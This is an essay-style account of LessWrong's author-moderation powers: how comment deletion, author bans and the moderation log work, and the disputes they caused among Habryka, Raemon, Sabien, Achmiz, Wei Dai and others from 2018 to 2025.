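# LessWrong's author-moderation settings and the dispute over criticism

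## How the settings work and why they were introduced (2017–2018)

LessWrong is an online forum for essays and discussion about how to reason well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, founded it in 2009 and seeded it with a long run of daily posts, the Sequences, which members still treat as common background. The forum also hosts much of the public writing on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for researchers, automatically appear on LessWrong, as Ruby, a member of the team that runs both sites, explains in *LessWrong FAQ*.

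Since February 2018, LessWrong authors with enough karma have been able to delete comments on their own posts and ban particular users from commenting on them. Karma is a user's score, based on other users' votes on their posts and comments. Bloggers have always had such powers on their own sites, but on a shared forum they usually belong to the moderators.

The settings came out of an effort to revive LessWrong. Around 2013, Yudkowsky turned mainly to fan fiction, and Scott Alexander, the site's other best-known writer, started a blog called Slate Star Codex. By 2015, activity on LessWrong was a fraction of what it had been, according to a history on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. A new team relaunched the site in late 2017 as LessWrong 2.0. Its welcome page credited the project to Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace and Matthew Graves, and listed an effective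 moderation system among its main goals. The old site had badly lacked one, and hostile users could return under new names after moderators banned them.

Habryka took the larger purpose of the relaunch from Anna Salamon, who had argued in an essay on the old site that the community needed a single shared conversation. Zack M. Davis (2026), in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, quotes the passage that Habryka singled out in September 2017 as very important to him. Salamon meant a place where people reply to one another, share a vocabulary, and build on arguments the group has already accepted. Readers would point out apparent errors, and authors would take the correction into account or answer it. Without such a place, Salamon wrote, nobody could assume that others had read the same things, and good posts scattered across private blogs and social media would not add up to anything.

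The writers who had left LessWrong for their own blogs could remove any comment there, so a forum that wanted them back had a reason to offer the same control. But a shared conversation depends on readers being able to point out mistakes where other readers will see them, and author moderation gives the person who made the mistake some control over whether that happens.

### Thresholds, styles and actions

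Habryka (2018), in *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, announced the settings on 18 February 2018. He had intended to do something like this since before the site's open beta, and he quoted his earlier promise to give trusted authors "their own sphere of influence on the discussion platform". He hoped this would make life better for the best authors and lead different moderation cultures to compete. A week later the developer Raemon (Raymond Arnold) expanded the idea into a proposal called Public Archipelago.

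An author's moderation power depends on the kind of post and the author's karma. Personal blog posts appear on the author's own page, and the homepage does not show them by default, according to LessWrong's guide to the two categories. Frontpage posts are those that moderators have promoted to the main shared listing. In the announcement, Habryka required 100 karma for authors to moderate their personal blog posts and 2,000 to moderate all their posts, including those on the Frontpage. The 2,000-karma power went live that day, and he expected the 100-karma power to follow in about a week.

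Ruby's FAQ, which gives the current rules, lists the lower threshold as 50 karma for personal blog posts, down from 100 at launch. The Frontpage threshold is still 2,000, although Habryka had expected to raise it once the team imported votes from the old site. Davis correctly dates the feature to 2018 but gives the thresholds as 50 and 2,000, and only the second applied at launch.

An author with 500 karma who publishes a personal blog post can ban a commenter they find impossible to deal with, either from that post or from all posts on which the author holds moderation rights. The author can also delete that person's existing comments. If a moderator promotes the post to the Frontpage, where the threshold is 2,000 karma, the author can no longer delete comments or ban anyone there. Moderators promote a post only if its author has allowed promotion, so an author who withholds permission keeps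 control of the comments but gives up most of the casual readers.

Habryka anticipated this problem. He reported that the team had spent a good while weighing two conflicting considerations about Frontpage posts. The Frontpage was a public forum and ought to reflect the views of the whole community, not only those of its most active authors. But the team also wanted its best authors to feel safe, and promotion to the Frontpage might feel like a punishment if it meant losing control of the discussion. After consulting some of the top contributors, including Yudkowsky, the team settled on a threshold of 2,000 karma as the best compromise. This protects established authors, but an author with 500 karma still loses the control Habryka was worried about when a post is promoted.

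Karma alone does not switch the tools on. An author must also choose a moderation style, and there are three:

- **Easy Going:** "I just delete obvious spam and trolling".
- **Norm Enforcing:** the author holds commenters to a specific set of rules and should write those rules down.
- **Reign of Terror:** "I delete anything I judge to be annoying or counterproductive".

In 2018 authors picked a moderation style once, in their user settings; Ruby now describes it as something they set on the post. They may also add their own moderation guidelines, which appear at the top of the comment section and at the bottom of the form for writing a new comment. The style is easier to miss. It appears below the comment box once a person starts typing. During a 2025 argument on the announcement page, one reader looked for it on Yudkowsky's profile and could not find it.

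The moderation style an author chooses is a statement of intent and does not change which moderation tools they have. Someone who has chosen Easy Going can delete a thread as thoroughly as someone who has chosen Reign of Terror. Ruby writes only that the team encourages authors to act consistently with the policy they have set.

Authors can take four moderation actions on their posts. They can delete a single comment, with the option of leaving a public notice and a reason. They can also delete a comment and every reply beneath it without trace, with the option of sending the commenter a private reason. Finally, they can ban a user from commenting on a particular post or on all of their posts. Neither ban affects what the user does elsewhere on the site, and only the site's moderators can impose a site-wide ban. Moderators can also limit how often someone may comment, and the site's software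 automatically applies such limits to people whom other users have heavily downvoted.

When someone deletes a comment, the site automatically sends its text to the commenter in a private message, so they can publish it elsewhere. Other readers don't receive the text, and if the author chose deletion without trace, nothing in the thread shows that the comment existed. Habryka also wanted a milder alternative to deletion that would let an author make a comment visible only to the author and the commenter, but he left that for later.

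### Objections at the launch

Said Achmiz, a prolific commenter on the site, replied within the week. He singled out one part of the scheme as unusually dangerous: the power to remove content or shut out a commenter "without leaving a clearly and publicly visible trace". He worried more about ordinary users having this power than about moderators having it. Another participant explained that someone with this power could ban the people they disliked and leave what looked like a balanced discussion with very little censorship.

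Achmiz asked for a public log of all moderation actions, covering author bans as well as deletions, like the one kept by lobste.rs, a link-sharing site for programmers. He called this the minimum and said that ideally the thread would be marked as well. He also cited Slate Star Codex, which Alexander ran under an avowed "Reign of Terror" policy while keeping a register of every ban and marking each one in red text in the thread that had provoked it. Achmiz thought this openness had helped give the blog its reputation for open-mindedness. On this view, authors could be as strict as they liked if everyone could see what they had done. Wei Dai's objection to authors having the power to ban at all became a major dispute only in 2025.

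A second critic doubted that debating the merits had any point. The critic wrote that the features existed because Yudkowsky had made the ability to block people and to delete without trace a condition of taking part, and the new site wanted his writing. The critic found the karma thresholds "suspiciously convenient" because they let Yudkowsky moderate his own promoted posts but, as far as the critic could tell, did not let most other authors moderate theirs. The critic thought the team had probably made the right trade, but objected to anyone presenting it as a matter of principle.

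Habryka conceded much of this. He wrote that Yudkowsky's unwillingness to cross-post his work without the ability to delete comments "was definitely a big consideration", and that he had left it out of the announcement so that the thread would not turn into a discussion of Yudkowsky's opinions. He then went through the features one at a time.

He said he had wanted to let people moderate their personal blogs before he spoke to Yudkowsky about the new site. Yudkowsky had not asked for control over Frontpage posts and would probably have been content to leave his writing on his personal page. The team gave writers that control because it wanted to promote the best posts without taking moderation away from the people who wrote them.

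Yudkowsky did request deletion without trace. Habryka had also thought of it independently, as a way of dealing with spam and repeat offenders. His example was a user known as Eugine, who had left more than 100 comments on a single post by the writer Ozy, where nobody would want a hundred stubs reading "deleted". A moderator had banned the account Eugine_Nier in July 2014 for harassing people with mass downvotes, but its owner kept coming back. Still, Habryka expected that the team would not have built the feature in its existing form without Yudkowsky. He said he had not considered a public log before Achmiz suggested one, but he liked the idea and did not expect Yudkowsky to object much.

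The critic was right about the feature that had alarmed Achmiz and only partly right about the rest. Habryka had publicly promised moderation powers for trusted authors before the 2018 announcement, which fits his account but doesn't establish whether the idea came before his first conversation with Yudkowsky. He does not seem to have directly answered the point about the thresholds. The spam argument is a good reason to have a tool for clearing floods of junk, but it gives little reason to let an author remove one serious criticism in the same way. With a log, authors could still clear junk, but any removal of serious criticism would be visible.

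### The moderation log

Some participants worried about how a log would work in practice. One thought an automatic log would help banned users evade detection by quickly showing them what the moderators had noticed, and suggested delaying entries by some days. In reply, someone suggested asking the people who ran lobste.rs whether this had happened to them. Another participant doubted that ordinary readers would ever leave a post to search a central list for its author's bans. A defender of the log compared it to financial accounts, which nobody broadcasts but people can check when they suspect something has gone wrong. One proposed improvement was a small flag on any post where moderation had occurred, linking to the relevant entries, with separate versions for actions by the author and by the site's team.

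The team chose the central list. In *Meta-tations on Moderation* (25 February 2018), Raemon wrote that the concerns about transparency and trust deserved a thorough answer, and committed the team to building the log that Achmiz had recommended. The log was running within months. LessWrong's *LW Moderation* post index dates the formal announcement to 12 June 2018.

Users criticized the log at once. Because of a bug, each entry named the person who had deleted the comment instead of its writer. The column for reasons was often empty because moderators deleted spam and double posts with a single click. The log also left out the text of the comments. One user objected that a log without the writers' names, the comments' text or the reasons for deletion offered no transparency at all. The developer who built the log soon fixed the names and proposed a separate view for deletions by non-moderators,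 since those were the ones the log was meant to expose.

Deciding whether to show the deleted text was harder, again because of Eugine. The moderators were removing about ten of his comments roughly once a week, many of them reposts that looked harmless on their own. Those who wanted the text hidden argued that he was after an audience and that a public archive would give him one. Others replied that hiding it would make honest users wonder what the moderators were concealing, and that the log could redact just his account. I think another participant had the better argument for showing it. A site with a single trusted team of moderators could perhaps do without the text, the participant said, but LessWrong had handed moderation to many authors with their own policies. Without the deleted comments, readers can't compare an author's stated policy with what the author actually removes.

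The log is still public. It lists deleted comments and, under the heading "Users Banned From Users", author bans. Years after the launch, a user reported in the announcement thread that only ten deleted comments were visible and that the list of author bans was surprisingly short and lacked some bans the user remembered seeing. A developer answered that a recent rework had accidentally removed the buttons for loading older entries, and promised to restore them within a day or so. The log is also hard to find. A reader of the FAQ once suggested adding a link and a short explanation, partly so that people would know their deletions and bans were publicly visible, and Ruby agreed to add it shortly. The FAQ's moderation section still does not explain the log.

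## The case for separate norms and its first tests (2018–2023)

Raemon began his argument for Public Archipelago, in *Meta-tations on Moderation*, by saying that the community had made a lot of progress on rationality, AI alignment and effective altruism in the five years or so before 2018. But much of it, he wrote, had happened on scattered blogs, in hard-to-search Facebook threads, in privately circulated Google Docs and in unrecorded conversations, so you had to know the right people to follow it. Some members thought it would be enough to bring all the good writers back at once, but Raemon doubted this because he still knew people he respected who found LessWrong inhospitable and posted there grudgingly or not at all. He admitted that if he didn't work on the site, he too would rather discuss a new idea on Facebook.

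Raemon thought the reason was that authors differ in the kind of discussion they can work with. On Facebook he could expect a manageable number of commenters who shared enough assumptions to help him improve an idea. On LessWrong, people criticized parts of a post that the argument didn't depend on, or made the author defend the basics again. He denied that he was just avoiding disagreement. His friends often told him he was wrong, but they usually tried to understand his goal first, so he could fix the idea or find a better one. Some authors also enjoy answering confrontational comments, while others find it draining, and the most popular authors get the most confrontational comments.

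Any single set of rules will therefore drive some people away. Raemon accepted that critics will hold back if authors can delete their comments. But authors who can't have the conversation they want will have it somewhere else, where the critics can't comment either, or won't have it at all.

Raemon's solution adapted a thought experiment by Scott Alexander, in which factions stop fighting over the laws of one country and settle separate islands. On LessWrong, each author would set the norms for their own posts, but everything would stay on one public site, where anyone could read it and respond. Raemon wanted some discussions in which everyone had to take certain ideas as given, and others in which commenters had to justify every claim to strangers. He also suggested personal blog posts where people could comment only in poetry.

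### Echo chambers and response posts

Raemon himself raised the problem that an author who claims to be running an advanced discussion may be wrong about the foundations, and may have shut out the people who could point this out. His main safeguard was the response post, a separate post criticizing the original, which even users under an author ban could write. He conceded that people who read only the original might think a controversial idea had more support than it did, and that the critic would not automatically reach the same readers. He considered the second point an advantage, because critics would have to write well to get attention. As proof that they could, he cited one of the most upvoted posts in the site's history, a critique of Yudkowsky's research institute by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

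Unlike most commenters, Karnofsky was a prominent critic with the time to write at length. In the discussion that followed, one participant gave a good counterexample. Richard Kennaway had commented on a post about meditation with a summary of a research paper. The comment was critical of meditation, and the participant called it the most valuable thing they had ever read on the subject. If the author had asked people not to criticize meditation, Kennaway could have written a response post, but he had never written a post of any kind and probably wouldn't have bothered. Someone replied that the author would almost certainly not have deleted the comment, and that the real problem was people's fear of deletion. That may be right, but readers lose the comment whether the author deletes it or fear of deletion keeps it from being written.

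Achmiz had a much lower opinion of the private discussions than Raemon did. He had read many Facebook threads in which rationalists discussed the community's usual topics, and found the rigor and the quality of the ideas low. Some threads had lowered his respect for prominent members. He and Raemon could both have been right, because Raemon credited his good threads to a few people he deeply respected, one or two of whom reliably turned up, and not to the average commenter.

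Another participant defended public discussion for a different reason, arguing that when one person in a group points out a mistake, everyone sees it immediately. Someone who had explained an idea in a series of private conversations would have to go back and correct each listener, and few people would do that.

### Early ideas and finished ones

Raemon also made what he called a stronger claim, that "punishing idea generation is worse than punishing criticism". He thought criticism was easier than generating ideas and that LessWrong had plenty of it. In a later exchange with Achmiz, he tied the claim to the stages an idea goes through. People first brainstorm and play with the idea, then refine it until it is coherent enough to evaluate. In the third stage they evaluate and revise it, and he thought comments like Achmiz's became useful at this point. If the idea still looks promising, someone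 works out how to test it rigorously and then does the research, which might cost thousands or millions of dollars. If it fails, its supporters admit this publicly.

Raemon thought it was harmful for a forum to punish people for doing the first two stages in public. He also considered the public admission of failure extremely important, but said that LessWrong's ideas seemed to stop at around the third stage. This weakens his case a little, because a forum that protects new ideas but rarely tests them will collect many that nobody has properly defended or given up.

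In a related objection, Achmiz said that if authors could put a post in a "collaborative mode", they would do it all the time, because defending ideas is hard and annoying. He could accept such a mode if the site also treated any idea discussed only there as speculation, and praised people for objecting when someone relied on it elsewhere. He doubted that Raemon's archipelago would include that norm. Raemon agreed that the system needed to address the problem. I think Achmiz's objection is the best one to the staged account, since an author who controls the comments also decides when an idea is ready for criticism. Achmiz also did not accept the premise about separate norms. He thought that, to a first approximation, one set was right for all conversations on LessWrong.

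Ben Pace had made a similar argument to Raemon's in 2018, while moderating a dispute between Achmiz and the writer Benquo. Pace wrote that a forum needs both a generative process that produces ideas and an evaluative process that sorts them. Pace promised that the team would build a better evaluative process and conceded that Achmiz was right to worry in the meantime. Pace also said that Achmiz's comments often contained very good ideas, but that they took little effort to write and felt aggressive to most of the writers Pace talked to. Pace feared they would "destroy the first stage before we get the second". About a week later the moderators gave Achmiz an official warning for demanding a lot of explanation from authors without making a similar effort to understand them. A second warning would bring a one-month suspension.

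It is hard to tell how much damage such comments did, even in Benquo's case. Achmiz later pointed out that within months Benquo had described this kind of criticism as "helpful and important". Habryka (2025), in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, recalled a thread that ended with Benquo giving up in frustration and planning to switch to Reign of Terror. These accounts don't contradict each other, since an author can hate an argument and still value the critic afterwards. But they make it risky to infer from an author's frustration that the site will soon lose them.

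### An emergency exit

Even people who liked the idea of an archipelago doubted that authors would build it. In the discussion of a follow-up post, one commenter predicted that most authors would use moderation only as an "eject button" in an emergency. The commenter thought that few authors had the energy to tend a comment section as Alexander did, that readers could not keep track of a different set of norms for each author, and that about five subforums would work better. Raemon replied that he eventually wanted groups to share islands, but that nobody yet knew who would trust whom to run one. He said that giving the powers to individual authors first would help people find out.

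The prediction held up well. Raemon later wrote that the archipelago "hasn't worked", and added, in quotation marks, that a real one "hasn't even been attempted". The team had spent several months on the features. He estimated that three to seven people had deliberately set a moderation style or guidelines, and that at least one had recently banned someone. He did not call the features a failure, because they had met Yudkowsky's condition for cross-posting, but they had not brought the much larger benefit he had hoped for. Achmiz objected that Yudkowsky still wasn't participating. Raemon answered that having someone occasionally cross-post Yudkowsky's writing was worth it.

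One participant suggested that LessWrong was too small for a fair test, with barely enough users for one community. The site had 42 posts in the week before that discussion and averaged about 500 comments a week. The guidelines were also easy to miss, and GreaterWrong, an alternative interface that Achmiz helped build, did not show them. So the low use could mean that authors didn't need separate norms, or that few people noticed they could have them.

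### Sabien's case against Socrates

Authors' moderation powers got a harder test in 2023. Duncan Sabien, whose essays often did well in the site's annual review, published "Basics of Rationalist Discourse", which set out standards for how people should argue. Achmiz criticized it, and the two argued again under a response post by Zack M. Davis. Sabien then said goodbye and, apparently at about that time, banned Achmiz from all of his posts. He had already banned Davis, who had written "This is insane" on a partial draft of "Basics" that Sabien had published by accident. Sabien said he feared a repeat.

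In April, after Raemon announced that the team was adjusting its moderation policy, a user proposed "Basics" as a standard for the whole site. Achmiz objected to adopting standards from a post that some users in good standing could not discuss. In *Killing Socrates*, Sabien (2023) then argued in general terms against a style of commenting that he associated with the site. Readers soon named Achmiz as an example of that style, though Sabien had not.

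Sabien asked readers to imagine an Athenian who believes the city will survive only as long as people have faith in its institutions. On this view, the city has to give more credit to people who build and maintain things than to those who stand by and criticize, or people will stop building. Sabien's Socrates got around this by attacking other people's positions without defending any of his own. His questions took him little effort, while the other person had to define terms and explain. Sabien thought a city needs one or two people like this to point out what others won't admit, but that it is in danger when a large part of the younger generation wants to be like Socrates.

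Sabien thought the same thing was happening on LessWrong. In his account, authors tolerate only so much criticism, often from people who don't write posts themselves, before they stop writing or leave. The most sensitive go first, which leaves more critics for each remaining author. The site then becomes less rewarding, and the next group goes too. Newcomers could slow this but not reverse it. He wanted commenters to help finish unfinished ideas instead of treating them as harmful.

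He based the essay on a comment by Vaniver, a moderator. When Vaniver asked authors what would get them to write more on LessWrong, they said harsh comments were a huge drawback, and the commenter they complained about most did not write posts.

One reader, who also found some of the people Sabien had in mind annoying, answered that the site could keep these critics as they were or lose them, but couldn't choose to have them with a better balance of criticism and construction. Gwern, a well-known essayist, thought that asking for examples was one of the skills LessWrong most lacked, and that authors should either give some or admit they had none yet. Sabien agreed that asking for examples was good, but objected to people who nearly always asked others to do the work and never did the same in return.

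The evidence about departing authors was thin. Someone cross-posted the essay to the EA Forum from an anonymous account. They claimed to have more than seven years and 2,500 karma there, and to have mostly stopped posting on both sites for exactly Sabien's reasons. Alicorn, however, said that no comment by Achmiz had ever seemed a waste of time, in what was at one point the second-highest-rated comment in the moderators' discussion of the dispute. A third user said they had never avoided posting for fear of criticism, but sometimes held back because nobody would step in if an argument went badly.

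Sabien suggested that the moderators ask about ten valued former contributors how they would have felt if the site had moved a quarter of the way toward the moderation he wanted. If five out of eight answered against him, he would update his view. Raemon wanted to ask more narrowly whether people would still share Sabien's particular concerns once the team was moderating more in general. Such a survey would have been more informative than another round of testimonials.

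### Posts that propose norms for everyone

When Achmiz complained about Sabien's author ban, Raemon told him it was "the current moderation policy working as intended". He gave three reasons for keeping such bans. Authors need to enjoy using the site. Some users are unbearable to certain people and fine for others, so a site-wide ban would be excessive. And authors don't have to lend their karma and reputation to other people's arguments. Someone under an author ban could still write a response post or use their shortform, a page for brief notes. Raemon admitted this was less convenient but thought authors' motivation to write mattered more.

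Raemon was more worried about posts that could change how everyone on the site was allowed to talk. He thought it "a little sketchy" that Sabien had called his preferred norms "the Basics" while blocking Davis. He thought it was sketchier to write *Killing Socrates*, which he read as a thinly veiled attempt to turn people against Achmiz. Achmiz couldn't reply there, and Raemon thought Achmiz's allies were also more likely than others to be banned. In 2018 Raemon had warned authors that the team would talk to them, and might remove their powers, if they criticized other users without letting them respond, and by his own reading *Killing Socrates* did that.

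Raemon leaned toward a new rule under which any post that promoted site norms as strongly as "Basics" did would have to be open to everyone. The software could not yet exempt one post from a ban covering all of an author's posts, so the team would need to build that feature. He expected the rule to make such posts less rewarding to write and considered that acceptable. He acknowledged that the boundary was blurry, since a post can introduce a concept that other people later turn into a norm. He would have been much less concerned if Sabien had titled the post "Duncan's Basics of Rationalist Discourse".

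Raemon repeated the proposal when he announced his preliminary verdict on the two men, but there is no sign that the team ever adopted it, though I think it should have. A response post is a reasonable substitute when the subject is one author's idea, but when an author proposes rules for everyone, the people who would have to follow them have a stronger claim to reply where others are deciding.

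### The verdict and the rate limit

Author bans let Sabien keep Achmiz off his own posts, but the two went on arguing under other people's. Raemon (2023) opened a public discussion on 14 April in *Moderation notes re: recent Said/Duncan threads*. Four days later he banned both men from the site until each reached an agreement with the moderators. They could credibly commit to changing their behavior, accept a technical restriction, or stop commenting on other people's posts.

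Raemon based this mostly on about six years of history. For the recent fight alone, he would have considered a ban of a week or so at most. Both men were among the most complained-about users. They generally obeyed explicit rules, but he thought each was trying to be a good citizen of "another country", a version of LessWrong the team did not want. He also valued them both. Achmiz had done important work on websites that kept the Sequences available and resisted intellectual fads.

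The disagreement with Sabien was mainly about enforcement. He wanted someone to correct misrepresentations within about a day, and Raemon would not promise the moderators' time for that. Sabien at first expected to be fine with most versions of the options, but he soon deactivated his account, despite having control over his own comment sections. A note on *Killing Socrates* now directs readers to his Substack.

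Raemon limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week. He described a pattern in which Achmiz would ask a question that readers upvoted, the author would answer, and Achmiz would call the answer useless. The exchange would then grow longer and angrier while fewer people voted on it. Raemon also objected to what he saw as pressure on authors to reply. Three comments would leave room for a question, an answer and a response, but stop the thread before the part he considered harmful. In effect, he was trying to keep the same commenter with a better balance, an option that Sabien's critic had said did not exist.

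Davis asked why the team needed a new restriction when any author who disliked Achmiz's comments could already ban him from their posts. By Davis's count, only three users had done so. He compared the measure to a town council taxing a single resident, and called a government that does this illegitimate. Raemon replied that one of the three hadn't known about the tool until someone pointed it out. He said that he and several other moderators would also have banned Achmiz from their own posts if they hadn't felt obliged as administrators to keep those posts open. He was willing to consider encouraging authors to use bans more.

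I think Davis was right that the team should have tried this first. It would have let authors who wanted Achmiz's comments keep them, as the archipelago was supposed to do. Raemon did plan a setting that would let authors exempt their posts from the limit. But he still worried about the problem he had started with in 2018. He said that people were developing new techniques off the site to avoid critics like Achmiz, and that their concepts reached LessWrong only after dozens of people had been using them for years.

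Raemon had invited Achmiz to argue against the rate limit, but the limit blocked Achmiz from replying for hours. Achmiz called the invitation "somewhat farcical". Raemon apologized, and the team released a feature that exempted chosen posts from the limit. Raemon applied it to relevant discussions of moderation. This gave rate-limited users something like the access he had proposed for norm-setting posts, but it didn't help users banned by an author.

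The rate limit lasted three months. When it expired, Raemon said he did not plan to apply it again unless a problem came up. Habryka later called the Sabien dispute one of the more understandable cases of Achmiz behaving badly, because Habryka had also been drawn into aggressive arguments with Sabien. His best guess was that without the dispute, the team would not have imposed the rate limit then but would have banned Achmiz from the site somewhat earlier than it did.

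## The 2025 argument over banning critics

In June 2025 another author, Gordon Worley, banned Achmiz from his posts over a comment about religion. In *Religion for Rationalists*, Worley (2025) had argued that most people, including LessWrong's mostly atheist readers, would be better off taking part in an organized religion. Worley, an atheist and practicing Zen Buddhist, thought religions offer meaning, community and guidance that people can't find elsewhere, and that some let their members keep searching honestly for the truth. He also told readers not to think of religions as being about truth in the sense rationalists usually mean.

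Achmiz replied that joining a religion is bad because it puts people under intense social pressure to believe false and very harmful things, even if nobody officially asks them to. He called Worley's remark about truth "absolutely typical anti-epistemology", using the community's term for bad rules of reasoning that protect false beliefs.

Worley announced the ban in his reply. He found the remark uncharitable and unkind, since he had set out his position in about 1,200 words. He wrote that he welcomed the criticism "but not the way you deliver it". He said that in years of arguing, Achmiz's comments had never left him feeling better off, and that they made him want to use LessWrong less. He later added that Achmiz was the only person he had banned, and that a somewhat better person might have stayed open to comments that felt like attacks.

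By 12 June the argument had moved to Achmiz's shortform. Achmiz had searched his comments back to the start of 2020 and found that he and Worley had barely interacted. Worley pointed to older threads, including one from 2018 that had left him drained. Achmiz reread it and said that other people had written the most critical comments. Worley had deleted several comments by one of these people and threatened a ban, and as far as Achmiz knew, that person had not commented on Worley's posts since.

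One user rewrote Achmiz's comment to be less rude, cutting 166 characters, and estimated that its rudeness fell from about 8 out of 10 to 4 or 5. Davis objected that the new version made weaker claims. It no longer called the false beliefs very harmful, and it said that converts "can" slide into vague thinking, rather than that they very quickly do. Davis was right about the wording, but the rewrite still plainly rejected Worley's thesis. Worley could reasonably dislike the tone without being hostile to criticism.

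The ban soon made one discussion harder for readers to follow. Under the same post, Achmiz had called effective altruism a religion, and Worley had said he was honestly curious what Achmiz meant. Achmiz could no longer answer there, so he replied on his shortform, quoting a post from two years earlier in which Worley had counted effective altruism as a religion. He also explained that it gives people a purpose, an ingroup and rules for living. Worley had since dropped that broad definition, but he agreed that effective altruism has many religious features and found the explanation far more charitable than Achmiz's tone had suggested. The two had a useful exchange despite the ban, but the answer is on a different page from the question. GreaterWrong lists three comments from Achmiz's shortform among the links to Worley's post, without indicating what they contain.

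### What a ban does to criticism

The wider argument took place under *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, seven years after Habryka posted it. Wei Dai, one of the site's longtime authors, wrote that the power to ban commenters demands too much of people's rationality, because authors have to judge critics when they are especially likely to be biased and are tempted to silence the harshest or most effective ones. He didn't trust himself with the power, had more or less committed never to ban anyone or to delete anything except obvious spam, and was wary of authors who did trust themselves. He later described this bias in himself. He would think a critique was a low-quality comment, notice that other people had upvoted it, try harder to understand it and change his mind.

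Habryka replied that a ban usually pushes a critic to write a response post rather than silencing them, and he thought such a post had a better chance of correcting the record than a reply deep in a thread. Wei Dai called such a ban "localized silencing". He said it also discourages other critics and makes the remaining criticism harder to find. He asked what an author would gain from a ban if it did neither.

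Habryka answered that the author gains control over who gets to use their audience. He thought a good author attracts about 95% of the attention a post receives, and that commenters shouldn't automatically get a share of it without doing comparable work. He said a critic with something worth reading could write their own post and earn karma for it. If readers of the original really needed to see it, the critic could ask someone else to link to it there, and if nobody thought it was worth linking, Habryka didn't find the loss very sad. He said that as an ordinary author he wouldn't use LessWrong without the ability to ban people, and that he would almost certainly ban Achmiz. At that point he still thought a site-wide ban would be a mistake, because Achmiz gave the site enough value elsewhere.

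Achmiz thought that giving critics an audience was exactly what a public forum should do. When he read a convincing idea, he first wanted to know what other people thought of it. They might have noticed problems he had missed, or know more about the subject, and he could learn a lot from how the author handled serious criticism. Wikipedia and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy put major criticisms on the same page as the idea, and he wanted critics on LessWrong to be as visible as the work they criticized. For the same reason, he found it bizarre that Worley had judged his comments by whether they benefited Worley. He said he wrote comments for everyone who took part in the discussion or read it, and the author was only one of those people.

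Response posts meet only part of this need. Habryka's system automatically adds a link to a response post below the post it criticizes, so a determined reader can find it. But many useful comments answer another comment, as Achmiz pointed out, and make little sense anywhere else. A short objection also needs a title and an introduction to work as a post. Habryka granted that there were some "trivial inconveniences", but these can be enough to stop someone from writing a useful objection, as one participant had argued in 2018.

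Wei Dai also asked why Habryka would trust a biased author to hide bad comments when other users could vote them down. Habryka answered that they almost never do. Most posts get few comments, and the site can't sort strictly by score because replies have to stay with the comments they answer. He considered karma "approximately irrelevant" to a comment's visibility, although he thought it worked very well for posts. He thought an author's decision to ban someone was a much stronger signal than the votes. Ideally, in his view, the ban would feed into the karma system and other users could outvote it.

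This is a good reason not to rely on votes alone. But LessWrong also uses karma to decide which authors can ban people, and Habryka complained that users could still collect a lot of it by leaving many bad comments. He called it a crude proxy for a history of good contributions. Even a perfect measure of those contributions would not address Wei Dai's concern that people who write well can still handle criticism badly.

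Unlike Habryka, Pace said he worried that bans suppress criticism. He thought disallowing them was a good default, but he didn't want people to imagine that this policy had no downsides. He knew of one occasional commenter who, he believed, had stolen a lot of money from another, and of someone who went around the internet spreading damaging falsehoods about a particular person. The victim in such a case would find it much harder to plead with a moderator than to ban the person, and might just stop writing. Another participant added that moderators can't see how people have treated each other elsewhere. In 2023, Raemon had given a similar reason for keeping author bans.

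These are good reasons to let people ban someone without explaining why, but they don't fit Worley's case. Achmiz said he and Worley had never dealt with each other outside LessWrong, so the moderators could have read their whole history.

Habryka had a more practical argument that did apply to Achmiz. He said that if authors couldn't ban people, the team would have to ban more people from the whole site, because users would more or less abandon LessWrong without active moderation. He preferred a middle ground in which authors who liked Achmiz's style could still let him comment on their posts. Another user objected that it was backwards to let authors decide who could point out their errors, and said a neutral moderator should step in when two users repeatedly clash. Habryka replied that moderation already took up a huge fraction of the staff's time.

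Wei Dai later asked what the team would do if an author banned their most effective critics. A moderator said it would depend on what happened next. If an author banned three people who had each written a decisive critique, those three could publish their comments together as a post, which might well get more karma than the original. If the author had only one critic and that person left the site, the moderator might take away the author's power to ban and ask the critic to come back. Wei Dai was surprised that the team had no written guidelines on this. A critic deciding whether to write a long comment can't know in advance whether the moderators would step in.

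### Ways to avoid someone without banning them

Wei Dai couldn't see why people who disliked a commenter needed to ban them instead of ignoring them. Several participants proposed alternatives to bans. Achmiz favored an ignore function like the one on GreaterWrong, which collapses a user's comments for anyone who ignores that user. Wei Dai proposed that authors keep a mute list. The site would hide a muted person's comments from the author and flag them for everyone else, along with any replies.

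Habryka said the team had considered a second comment section at the bottom of the page, where authors could move comments they didn't want to deal with. Pace suggested giving each author a limited allowance of bans, with bans on users with more karma using up more of it. He was most excited about showing response posts directly under the original post, above the comments, in the same compact boxes the Frontpage uses.

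| Design | Author | Critic | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore function | Sees the critic's comments collapsed and can still open them | Comments as usual | Sees every comment |
| Mute-and-flag | Does not see the critic's comments or the replies to them | Comments under a visible flag | Sees every comment and knows which ones the author has muted |
| Second comment section | Can move comments out of the main discussion | Can comment, but fewer people will notice | Has to scroll down and may lose the context |
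| Budget of bans | Has to save bans for the worst cases | Is harder to ban with high karma | Loses fewer established critics |
| Response posts above the comments | Can prepare before opening a critique | Gets a prominent place but has to write a post | Sees that a critique exists before reaching the comments |

Pace thought that ignoring someone doesn't work in a group. He compared it to a conversation where one person ignores another but everyone else talks to both. The ignored person still affects where the conversation goes, so either the author ends up responding to them indirectly, or the author stops joining those threads and other people learn not to reply to the ignored person, who gradually gets left out without knowing why. Pace would rather have two conversations, one with that person and one without.

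Achmiz answered that LessWrong's comments already worked this way. Each top-level comment starts its own thread, and an author who dislikes someone can skip every thread that person starts. Pace replied that in his experience people don't stay in their own threads. A third person joins an exchange between two others, one of them answers, and soon the author is in a conversation that includes the person they wanted to avoid. Achmiz suggested collapsing only that person's comments and leaving the replies open. He also pointed out that an author who bans someone accepts losing every conversation that person would have started, so it would be inconsistent for the author to object to collapsing those conversations.

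Achmiz was right about that, but Pace also worried that readers might take an author's silence to mean that the author had no answer. Worley gave the same reason for not simply ignoring Achmiz. He said many readers would take silence as acceptance of the criticism, especially if they had upvoted it. Habryka thought Achmiz had made this worse, and quoted an old comment in which Achmiz wrote that readers should consider an author ignorant if nobody answered a basic request for clarification. Achmiz replied that other people could answer for the author, and that authors ignored his comments all the time. He wanted readers to wonder why an author hadn't responded to a good objection, and said that authors who didn't want this could publish a list of the people they ignored.

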